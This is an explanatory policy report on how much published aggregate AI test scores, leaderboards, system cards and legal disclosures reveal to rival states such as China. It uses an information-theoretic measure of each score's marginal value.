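# What Published Aggregate AI Test Scores Reveal to Rival States

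## Test scores and the governments that read them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models test them and publish the results, and so do a growing number of government bodies. They usually publish a summary, such as an average, a ranking, a trend line or a score for an unnamed model. Customers and regulators read these figures, and so do other governments, including some that regard the publishing country as a rival. The United States and China are the main pair of rivals in AI. Suppose an American agency reports that a model answered 83 out of 100 test questions correctly. What would an analyst in Beijing learn about American AI from that score that nobody there already knew?

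What a published score reveals to a rival state depends partly on how testers produced it, because their choices affect the score almost as much as the model does.

### How a test produces a score

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. Most published figures come from benchmarks, which are evaluations that use a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule so that testers can compare many models. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, is a multiple-choice exam of about 16,000 questions on school and university subjects.

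Testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union set out the procedure for testing a model in July 2026, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). The tester writes a prompt, sends each task to the model and grades the answers. A short program can grade multiple-choice answers. A second language model often grades longer answers using a written marking scheme, and the tester should check a sample of its marks against human ones. Models can answer the same question differently on a second try, so testers often run several attempts at each task. They then combine the attempts into a mark for each task, and the marks into a score for the whole set.

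Testers can score repeated attempts at a problem in several legitimate ways. Say a model solves a hard problem in three of ten attempts. Averaging the attempts gives a score of 0.3. The pass@10 rule, which counts the problem as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds, gives 1, and a majority rule gives 0. Pass@10 makes sense if the worry is a patient attacker who will keep trying, and the average makes sense for an ordinary user who will ask once. Two published scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable if the testers chose different rules.

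Most of the detail disappears in the second step. Item-level results record which individual tasks a model passed or failed, and an aggregate score summarises them in a single figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that puts many benchmarks on one scale, uses averages largely because item-level results are unavailable for many tests. Models with similar averages can be very different. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared open models by subject and found that in 29.5% of pairs, the model that did better on science questions did worse on questions about art and sports.

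An average score can also hide how consistently a model answers the same question. NIST's *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two sets of tasks, one on small tables of data and the other on whether logical statements were valid. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each. On the tables, the models were fairly consistent across attempts at the same question, and the differences were between questions. On the logic problems, their answers to the same question varied more. Anyone deciding whether to rely on such a model would want to know which pattern it followed, which can't be determined from the average alone.

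*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish item-level results by default, since researchers need them to find bad questions and check what a test measures. This is a good scientific argument, but a foreign analyst could also learn much more from item-level results than from an average.

Chance also affects scores. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute on the website of the country's industry ministry, ISED, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range one would expect if the tester repeated the test with similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. A second model that scores 87% may be no better. The interval narrows as the number of questions grows. By similar arithmetic, a score of 83% on a benchmark of 16,000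 questions has a margin of error of only about 0.6 points either way.

A long benchmark can measure a model's score very precisely, but it is a much less precise measure of what the model can do, because scores also depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to get the model's best performance. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a 2024 exercise in which three government institutes ran the same model on the same reading-comprehension test. The British team gave it basic instructions and got 73.3. Singapore's added four worked examples and got 77.5. The Americans had the model reason step by step, under detailed instructions tuned for this test, and got 82.7. The spread of more than nine points is about fifteen times the margin of error from chance on a test the size of MMLU.

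Scores also depend on how much reasoning the tester lets the model do before it answers, which company's servers it runs on, and whether the developer's safeguards are switched on. Good practice is to record all of these settings. That documentation may be as useful to a rival's analyst as the score itself, because without it the analyst cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a hurried test.

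### Models that outsiders can test and models they cannot

The 2024 exercise used Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that a developer sets by training. The three benchmarks were also public. An analyst in Beijing with enough hardware could have run the entire exercise, so the published scores saved some labour but revealed almost nothing about the model itself.

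A closed model is available only through its developer. Customers the developer accepts can query it, but they cannot switch off its safeguards, and it may refuse the tasks that most interest a foreign defence ministry, such as writing an attack on a computer network. A government institute that tests the model with safeguards off may therefore publish a score that no customer could reproduce.

An unreleased model is one that a company has built but outsiders cannot use, though some models are available to a few outsiders before their public release. Anthropic, an American developer, at first gave its Mythos model only to a limited group of companies and organisations, which used it to look for security flaws, and released a public version with extra guardrails in June 2026, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Until then, a published score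 was one of the few things that everyone else could learn about the model.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts the information that government institutes might share with friendly institutes abroad by how much damage a leak would do. Her most sensitive class includes pre-release test results shared before the model is released. If the institute shares the same results after release, they fall into a less sensitive "gray area", where the risk depends on the level of detail. She discusses leaks of privately shared information, but publication gives rivals the results immediately, so her caution applies at least as strongly to published scores.

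Testers sometimes publish a score for "Model A" instead of naming the model. This protects the developer only as long as readers cannot work out which model it was.

### Who publishes the scores

Developers publish many of the scores themselves, often on the day they release a model, and they have an interest in high scores. Independent testers, including university groups and nonprofits such as METR, run their own benchmarks or repeat other people's. Governments began testing later. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues that a state-backed tester can bring national security expertise that other testers lack, and that repeating tests lets a government track capabilities over time.

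Rival states can read only the test results that a government or company chooses to publish. Government testers depend on the companies for access to models, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers reports that the British institute would not get to test new models from either company. Some government tests are also never made public. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) points out that states have strategic reasons to conceal the tasks, data and standards they use for AI in diplomacy and intelligence.

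Several governments pool some of this work. Their institutes founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members are the European Union, the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. China is not a member. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) committed members to work towards common testing practices, possibly with joint tests, and to share results "as appropriate", which left each government to decide what to hold back. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. Members' interests in the group differ. NIST's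 *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives countering "authoritarian influence" as one American aim.

The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, part of NIST in the Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directed it to make voluntary testing agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and the state of international competition. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By October 2026 it had been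 renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). It published as CAISI until June 2026, when administration officials told it to stop publishing.

### What a rival would want to know

Governments use a rival's test scores most directly to estimate what its best models can do and whether they are ahead. A country that learns that a rival's model can find software flaws its own models miss has reason to fix its software sooner. It may also change how much it spends or whom it buys from. The United States values this knowledge about China. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, praises CAISI for showing publicly how leading Chinese models compare with American ones, and for publishing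 the security weaknesses it found in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Computing power is harder to see and possibly more useful. Training a strong model takes many specialised chips, and the United States restricts China's access to the most advanced ones, explicitly to protect its lead (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). If a Chinese model scores surprisingly well because its developer had more chips than Washington thought, chips are getting past the controls. If the developer found a way to train the same model on fewer chips, tighter controls will achieve less than their supporters hope. For Beijing, the useful figure is how much hardware was used to train an American model, because China would need roughly that much to match it.

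The value of a lead depends on the pace of progress. A six-month gap that is closing calls for a different policy from one that is growing, and a rival's belief about which it faces may affect how carefully it works. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory study in which pairs of participants raced under fixed rules. Risky moves brought faster progress, and the experimenters varied how much private risk those moves carried. Falling behind led participants to take more risks, though behaviour in a game may not carry over to governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. If so, a published trend line could do harm even if the rival gained no technical knowledge from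 it.

### Harmless summaries or intelligence

Many people who work on testing would say that an average score is about the safest thing an evaluator can publish, because it contains no method that would help someone train a better model or build a weapon. The Canadian post partly supports this view. It asks evaluators to be as transparent as possible, and scores are not on its list of what to withhold, which covers dangerous test material, techniques for getting around safeguards, and enough of the test questions to keep developers from training on them. But the list is meant to guard against criminals and contaminated tests more than foreign intelligence services.

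The same number looks like intelligence to someone in a security ministry, because it shows who leads and by how much. Thurnherr adds that leaked results can steer a competitor towards lines of research it had not thought promising. Learning that something works is valuable even without learning how. The American government also seems to treat test results as intelligence, since it told CAISI to judge the state of the competition by testing both sides' models. But CAISI found the weaknesses in DeepSeek's models by examining the models themselves, which anyone could download. A government can learn a lot by running a rival's model, but almost nothing from an average that the rival published.

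A government need not hide everything a rival would like to know. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their own territory because less uncertainty made accidental escalation less likely.

The International Network has not settled what its own members should share and what they should keep back. After the San Diego meeting, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed this among the questions still open, and said it would probably be less difficult for ordinary public benchmarks than for tests of dangerous capabilities.

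## How to measure what a score gives away

Marginal information is one measure a government institute can use to decide what to publish. It is the amount by which a published score narrows a rival's estimate beyond the public baseline, which is everything the rival could already learn without that score. Even a precise score has very little marginal information if analysts in Beijing already know the model's ability almost exactly, while a rough score has a lot if they know only that the model exists.

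In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much uncertainty it should remove, on average, about the quantity under study. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) reviews the field that grew partly from his paper and sets out the mathematics. Security researchers use the same quantity, which they call mutual information and measure in bits, to work out how much of a secret a computer program leaks. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) describes uncertainty as the average number of yes/no questions an attacker would need to pin down the secret by asking the best possible questions, so gaining one bit saves the attacker one such question.

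### One score, two rivals' estimates

Suppose that a rival's estimate of a model's ability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that the published score equals the true ability plus a normally distributed error. Then

gain = ½ · log₂(1 + σ²/s²) bits

Here σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the rival's estimate before publication, so the rival thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the true value lies within σ of its best guess. The standard error s is the typical distance between the published score and the model's true ability. The logarithm log₂ is the number of times 1 must be doubled to reach the number in brackets, so log₂(8) is 3. *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, by Guo, Shamai and Verdú, gives this formula for noisy communication lines, where σ²/s² is the ratio of signal to noise. It also gives the error that remains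 after the signal is received. Together, the two results mean that each bit gained halves the rival's standard deviation.

The formula needs a scale of ability, such as the one CAISI (2026) used to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. CAISI's method resembles item response theory, which examiners developed to place students and exam questions on a single scale. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 200 points stronger has a 75% chance and one 400 points stronger has a 90% chance. The examples below use this scale to illustrate the arithmetic and do not describe any real country's estimates.

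When nobody outside the company has tested an unreleased model, a rival can estimate its ability only loosely from the developer's earlier models. In this example, the standard deviation of the rival's estimate, σ, is 200 points. An institute then publishes a score with a standard error, s, of 50 points. The score gives the rival ½ · log₂(1 + 200²/50²) = ½ · log₂(17), or about 2.0 bits, and reduces the standard deviation of its estimate from 200 points to 49.

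A model that has been on sale for months already appears on many leaderboards, so the rival's σ might be only 40. A score with the same error of 50 then gives ½ · log₂(1.64), or about 0.36 bits, and reduces the rival's standard deviation from 40 to 31. The rival gained nearly six times as much information from the unreleased model's score, even though the institute published the same kind of figure with the same precision in both cases.

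### Where the measure can mislead

The publisher has to guess σ, since only the rival knows how much it already knows. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) treats the gain from a test as depending on both the test and the starting belief, and develops a version of the measure for cases where that belief is in doubt. A publisher could more simply calculate the gain for several values of σ. With s = 50, it is 0.36 bits at σ = 40, about 1.2 bits at σ = 100 and 2.0 bits at σ = 200. An institute that can't rule out σ = 200 should probably plan for 2.0 bits.

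The formula also gives only an average, and a surprising score can reveal much more. Suppose the rival estimates a released model's score at 1,000 points, with a standard deviation of 40, and the institute publishes a score of 1,200. The rival's standard deviation still falls only to 31, but its best guess moves to 1,078. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures in bits how far a belief has moved. By that measure the rival has gained 2.8 bits, about eight times the average. The two measures agree when averaged over all the scores the rival thought possible, but not for each score. An institute can check how surprising a score would be to the rival before publishing it.

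A measure based only on uncertainty can miss whether an estimate has become more accurate. *Belief in Information Flow* makes this objection with the example of an attacker who is quite sure of a password, tries it and fails. The attacker is now less certain, so the measure would count no gain, although the attacker has learned something. Published scores can have the opposite effect. Suppose a rival correctly estimates a model at 1,000 points with σ = 200, and a developer publishes an inflated score of 1,150 with a claimed error of 50. The rival's estimate moves to about 1,141 and its standard deviation shrinks to 49. The formula counts this as a gain of 2.0 bits, but the rival is now confident in a wrong estimate.

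Bits do not measure usefulness either. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that mutual information suits a channel that someone uses many times, whereas an attacker may have to act on a single output. Researchers have therefore proposed measuring how much the output improves the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try, or weighting each guess by its value to the attacker. For example, a defence ministry may only need to know whether a model is above the level at which the ministry would have to rebuild its networks. If that level is exactly at the ministry's best guess and σ is 200, a score with s = 50 raises its chance of being right from 50% to about 92%. If σ is 40 and the level is 200 points above its best guess, the ministry was almost certainly right already, and the score will rarely change its decision.

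Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, so a gain of 100 points may be a bigger improvement at one part of the scale than at another. This matters less when measuring in bits, because *Optimal experimental design* shows that the expected information gain stays the same under any one-to-one rescaling of the unknown quantity, even an uneven one. But a bell curve is no longer a bell curve when its scale is stretched unevenly, so the short formula above would become an approximation.

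### From item-level results to a yes or no

*On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) reports no universal agreement on which measures of information are valid, and sets out minimal requirements instead. One is that if someone could produce the results of experiment B from those of experiment A without knowing the true answer, A must count as at least as informative as B. Anyone with item-level results can calculate the score on each benchmark, then use those scores to calculate a composite index. The index is enough to place the model in a band or check whether it passes a threshold. Each step towards less detail therefore either reduces what a rival can learn or leaves it the same, and the task is to measure the size of any reduction.

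A rival who sees only a total score instead of item-level results may lose surprisingly little information about a model's overall ability. The variant of item response theory that CAISI chose assumes that tasks differ only in difficulty. If that is right and the analyst knows the difficulties, the number of tasks solved is as informative about ability as the individual results. But item-level results also help a rival measure the gap between the model and its own. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both and much of the noise cancels out. If each model's score has a standard error of 3 points and the results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap is 3 points for an analyst with item-level results and 4.2 points for one with only the two averages.

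Separate benchmark scores show where a model is strong, which a composite score does not. CAISI's composite put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 999, yet DeepSeek's model scored slightly higher on all three mathematics benchmarks. It trailed mainly on a private software test (44% to 60%), an abstract reasoning test (46% to 63%) and a set of computer security challenges (32% to 46%). *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people do almost perfectly on certain visual puzzles and little better than chance on hard science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so no single index can rank people and models correctly on both. Some publishers release both a composite and its component scores. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an index that averages three benchmarks, and the company publishes the three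 scores alongside it.

Replacing the index with a band reduces the rival's gain more. In the earlier example of the unreleased model, with σ = 200 and s = 50, the index gives the rival 2.0 bits. Suppose the institute instead reports only which of four bands the model falls in, where the two middle bands are each 200 points wide and meet at the rival's best guess. The gain then falls to about 1.35 bits. If the institute reports only whether the model scored above or below that guess, the gain is about 0.75 bits.

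A yes/no statement gives at most 1 bit on average, and only when the test is free of error and the rival thought both answers equally likely. If the rival was already 90% sure of the answer, an error-free test gives about 0.47 bits on average. The statement gives 0.15 bits in the nine cases out of ten where it confirms what the rival expected, and 3.3 bits when it contradicts it. Reporting only whether a model has crossed a high threshold would therefore reveal little while models stayed below it, and a good deal when one crossed it. Publishing only the crossings doesn't avoid this, because a rival that knows the institute has tested a model can read silence as a no.

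### What blurs a score

All of this depends on s, and the easiest part of s to calculate is the error due to the limited number of tasks. Miller gives the standard error of a pass rate as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks passed and n is the number of tasks. With 40 tasks and a 50% pass rate, the error is about 8 percentage points. If all 40 tasks were equally hard, that would be about 58 points on CAISI's scale, close to the s = 50 in the examples.

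The same 40 tasks are much less informative about a model that passes nearly all of them. At a 95% pass rate, the error on the pass rate shrinks to 3.4 percentage points, but the error on ability grows to about 130 points, because a strong model and a far stronger one would both pass almost everything. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, which includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies that index to FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. A score of 50% on the Tier 4 problems fixes a model's place on the index to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% leaves an error of about 4. The post's simple mathematical model is least reliable at such extremes, but the error is surely larger there. A rival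 can therefore learn little more than a lower limit on a model's ability from a near-perfect score on an old test.

A score on similar tasks gives less information than a score on the same number of varied tasks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Scores on 40 randomly chosen tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 percentage points. When the 40 tasks came from just two projects, the standard deviation was 9.0 points, about the same as for 26 random tasks. Miller found a much larger effect on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, where allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

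Published error bars are often too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines understate standard errors by 40 to 60%, which would make the true errors roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual method for calculating error bars is unreliable when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. A rival that trusts a reported error of 50 when the true error is 100 will believe it has gained 2.0 bits when it has gained 1.2, and will be too confident in its new estimate.

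Even an honestly reported margin of error may not cover what a rival wants to know. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions, and the margin of error is larger for the second. A foreign government presumably doesn't care about the particular questions, so the larger margin belongs in the formula.

The differences between attempts and between testers' methods also belong in s. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) reports on 60,000 attempts by AI agents at SWE-bench Verified tasks. A score based on one attempt per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the attempt used. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) covers tests of two models on 50 tasks in three harnesses. Changing the harness, which is the software that gives an agent its tools and decides when it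 should stop, moved a model's pass rate by up to 8 points. CAISI says its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, harnesses and how much text the model may process.

The squares of independent errors add, so the largest error accounts for most of the total. CAISI's 95% intervals in the DeepSeek evaluation run from about ±27 to ±46 points, or standard errors of roughly 14 to 23. If differences in elicitation and settings add an independent error of 44, a sampling error of 23 becomes a total error of about 50. Using 23 instead of 50 in the formula would overstate the gain for the unreleased model as 3.1 bits rather than 2.0.

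Better testing therefore gives rivals more information. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, has recalibrated time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0, and fewer attempts now end in timeouts and errors. This makes the scores more useful to everyone, including foreign analysts. Cutting s from 50 to 25 would raise the gain for the unreleased model from 2.0 bits to 3.0. Leaving out the error bar would be a weak defence, because a rival could estimate s from the public results of earlier systems. Qiu used such results from ten systems to predict how much the spread of scores would grow when the tasks came from fewer projects, and for a typical new system the predictions were within 3% in most of the designs tested.

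### Repeated releases

Institutes usually test a model on more than one benchmark and publish more than once. Suppose an institute publishes four scores for the unreleased model, each with s = 50 and independent errors. Their average has an error of 50/√4, or 25, so the rival gains ½ · log₂(65), about 3.0 bits. The first score gives 2.0 bits, and the next three add only 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, because the earlier scores have already narrowed the rival's estimate.

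An institute that judged each release separately would count 2.0 bits four times and get a total of 8. That is far too high if all the scores are for a single model, but it could be about right for four different unreleased models if one model's ability revealed nothing about another's. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) addresses a similar problem in computer systems that leak information in several places, and derives limits on the total leak from the leaks of the parts. An institute could use limits like these if the combined effect of its releases were too hard to calculate.

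Errors that the scores share do not average out. Suppose the 50-point error in each score combines a 40-point error common to every test, caused for example by the same team's weak elicitation, with an independent 30-point error (40² + 30² = 50²). The table gives the rival's total gain in bits, again starting from σ = 200.

| Number of scores | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
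| 1 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| 2 | 2.52 | 2.18 |
| 4 | 3.01 | 2.26 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 2.33 |

When errors are mostly shared, the total never passes 2.35 bits, however many scores the institute publishes. Survey statisticians have a formula for the effect of shared errors, which Qiu applies to benchmarks. Compared with independent results, shared errors multiply the variance of an average of m results by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variance that the results have in common. Here ρ is 40²/50², or 0.64, so the factor for four scores is 2.92, and the four are worth about as much as 1.4 independent ones.

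Shared errors of this sort are common. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath's first version contained errors, which would have lowered every model's score. Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of them private, it performed at the level of an American model released eight months earlier. More results from DeepSeek's selection would have made a reader more confident in the two-month estimate.

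Shared errors matter much less to a rival that wants to know how fast models are improving. If one team tests two successive models in the same way and its methods understate both scores by the same amount, the error cancels when a reader subtracts one score from the other. In the example above, the error on the difference would be about 42 points, compared with 71 if all the errors were independent. A rival can therefore use a series of scores from a single careful tester to measure the pace of progress more accurately than the ability of any one model. The rival may also want to forecast the next model in the series. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) discusses a version of Lindley's measure for predictions, which would measure how much a published score narrows that forecast.

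## What companies, leaderboards and laws already make public

Private bodies have already removed most of a rival state's uncertainty about models on general sale, so an official score can reduce only what remains. By December 2026 an analyst in Beijing could read independent leaderboards, company safety reports and securities filings, and download the strongest open-weight models to test in the office. Very little of this material covers unreleased models.

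### Independent leaderboards

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from all the main developers, combines nine evaluations into one Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November 2026, the highest of the 74 models in its comparison group, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Such scores can appear on the day a model is released because some developers give the company early access. Artificial Analysis (2026) disclosed that it tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic before the model's release.

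The Artificial Analysis index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability, and the company also publishes the score on each evaluation. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on FrontierCode, a test of changes to real software, with 46%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first on a set of 40 hard physics questions, with 72%. Tests with private questions or held-out answers now make up 60% of the index, so a rival can't see all the questions. Developers can't easily inflate their scores on these tests by training on them, which makes the scores more useful to a foreign analyst, who could not have produced them alone.

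The company also reports scores at different levels of reasoning effort. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much per task.

The index is a poor guide to the pace of progress because its contents keep changing. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the version in use on 1 September. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* lists its score on version 4.3 as 53. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on version 5, and a reader who compared that with the 66 would conclude that Anthropic's best model had got slightly worse.

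Epoch AI designed its Capabilities Index for comparisons over longer periods. Epoch AI explains that the index combines 41 benchmarks and uses models tested on more than one of them to estimate their relative difficulty. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, against 169 for Astra. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so Fable's five-point lead equals about four months of progress. Epoch also scores models by subject. Lee's earlier breakdown, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software.

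Epoch also publishes its margins of error. Its 90% interval for OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, runs from 140.9 to 143.7, which spans about ten weeks of progress. If an institute published an equally precise general score for such a model, with independent errors, the rival would gain ½ · log₂(2), or half a bit, of information. The real gain would usually be smaller, since the institute would probably use some of the same benchmarks, and its errors would then be correlated with Epoch's.

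Leaderboards reveal much less about computing power. Artificial Analysis lists the price of running each model, and Fable 5.2 took 44 minutes and $26.54 per task. But a price includes an unknown profit margin and doesn't show what the model cost to train. Researchers who track chip shipments provide better evidence about hardware. By Epoch's count, 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and the amount added each quarter doubles every nine months. These national totals don't show how much of the hardware went into any one model.

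### What developers publish about their own models

Developers usually announce test results when they release a model, and the largest developers also publish a system card, a long document on the model's tests, behaviour and safeguards. OpenAI reported in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Scores this close to the maximum give only a lower limit on the model's ability.

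Companies also publish verdicts on the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places the model at CB-1, a level meaning it could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to make a new weapon. The two thresholds create three bands, so the verdict gave a reader who had thought all three equally likely at most log₂(3), or about 1.6, bits of information on average. A rival that had followed Anthropic's earlier models would have gained less.

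Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gives Mythos only to approved organisations, but a rival can infer most of its general ability from Fable's public scores. The rival still can't see how the model performs on the biology and cybersecurity work that Fable's safeguards block.

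System cards are a weak source on computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to more than 70 pages but devotes only about a page to data and training, and less to OpenAI's internal use of the model. The cards are more useful on the pace of progress, because each one ties a model's test results to a date. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days later. Rivals don't have to read the cards themselves, because the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes through each major one section by section within days of publication. His *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) covers OpenAI's own version of Epoch's index.

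Companies also publish a little about unreleased models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on its coverage of unreleased models and on what the company redacts. One heading refers to "Mythos 5 and Model 2", which shows that Anthropic was assessing a second model that it preferred not to name there.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework describing how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that the framework has to cover models the company uses only internally.

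These developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require numerical scores or prescribe a benchmark or scale, so a company could probably comply by stating that its model stayed below the company's own threshold. Companies may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

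SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, by default every three months, of their assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. A rival would learn more from these summaries, but the law exempts them from public-records requests.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. It mainly requires companies to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither duty involves publishing test scores.

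The frameworks themselves contain little that a rival can measure. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median grade was 18%. Many of the thresholds use words like "severe" without a measurable condition, so a foreign analyst who reads that a model has stayed below such a threshold can't tell which tasks it failed.

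When a company publishes a transparency report because SB 53 requires one, it confirms that the model took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. But the leading American developers probably passed that level some time ago, so Beijing learns almost nothing from the confirmation.

Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the American public to describe their business, spending and risks to investors. Because misleading statements can bring penalties, a filing is somewhat more credible than a launch post. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic stated in an October 2026 filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code its staff contributed in September. The filing also put the daily code contributed per engineer at over 45 times its 2024 level. A rival could read this as evidence that AI is speeding up American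 AI research, although more code does not mean proportionally more progress.

Filings show the size of the whole hardware market. The chipmaker Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). These figures help an analyst estimate how many chips Nvidia sold, but they do not show which developers used them to train which models.

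### Open-weight models

Open-weight models reveal the most to a rival state, because the state can run its own tests on them. In November 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had broken into six recent versions of Firefox in an offline experiment, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to attack the flaws those fixes repaired. A ministry worried about its own computers would probably learn more from this result than from GLM-5.3's place on any index.

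Published scores also show how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days an open-weight model took to reach a score that a closed model had already achieved. On 3 December the lag was 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 scored about the same as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

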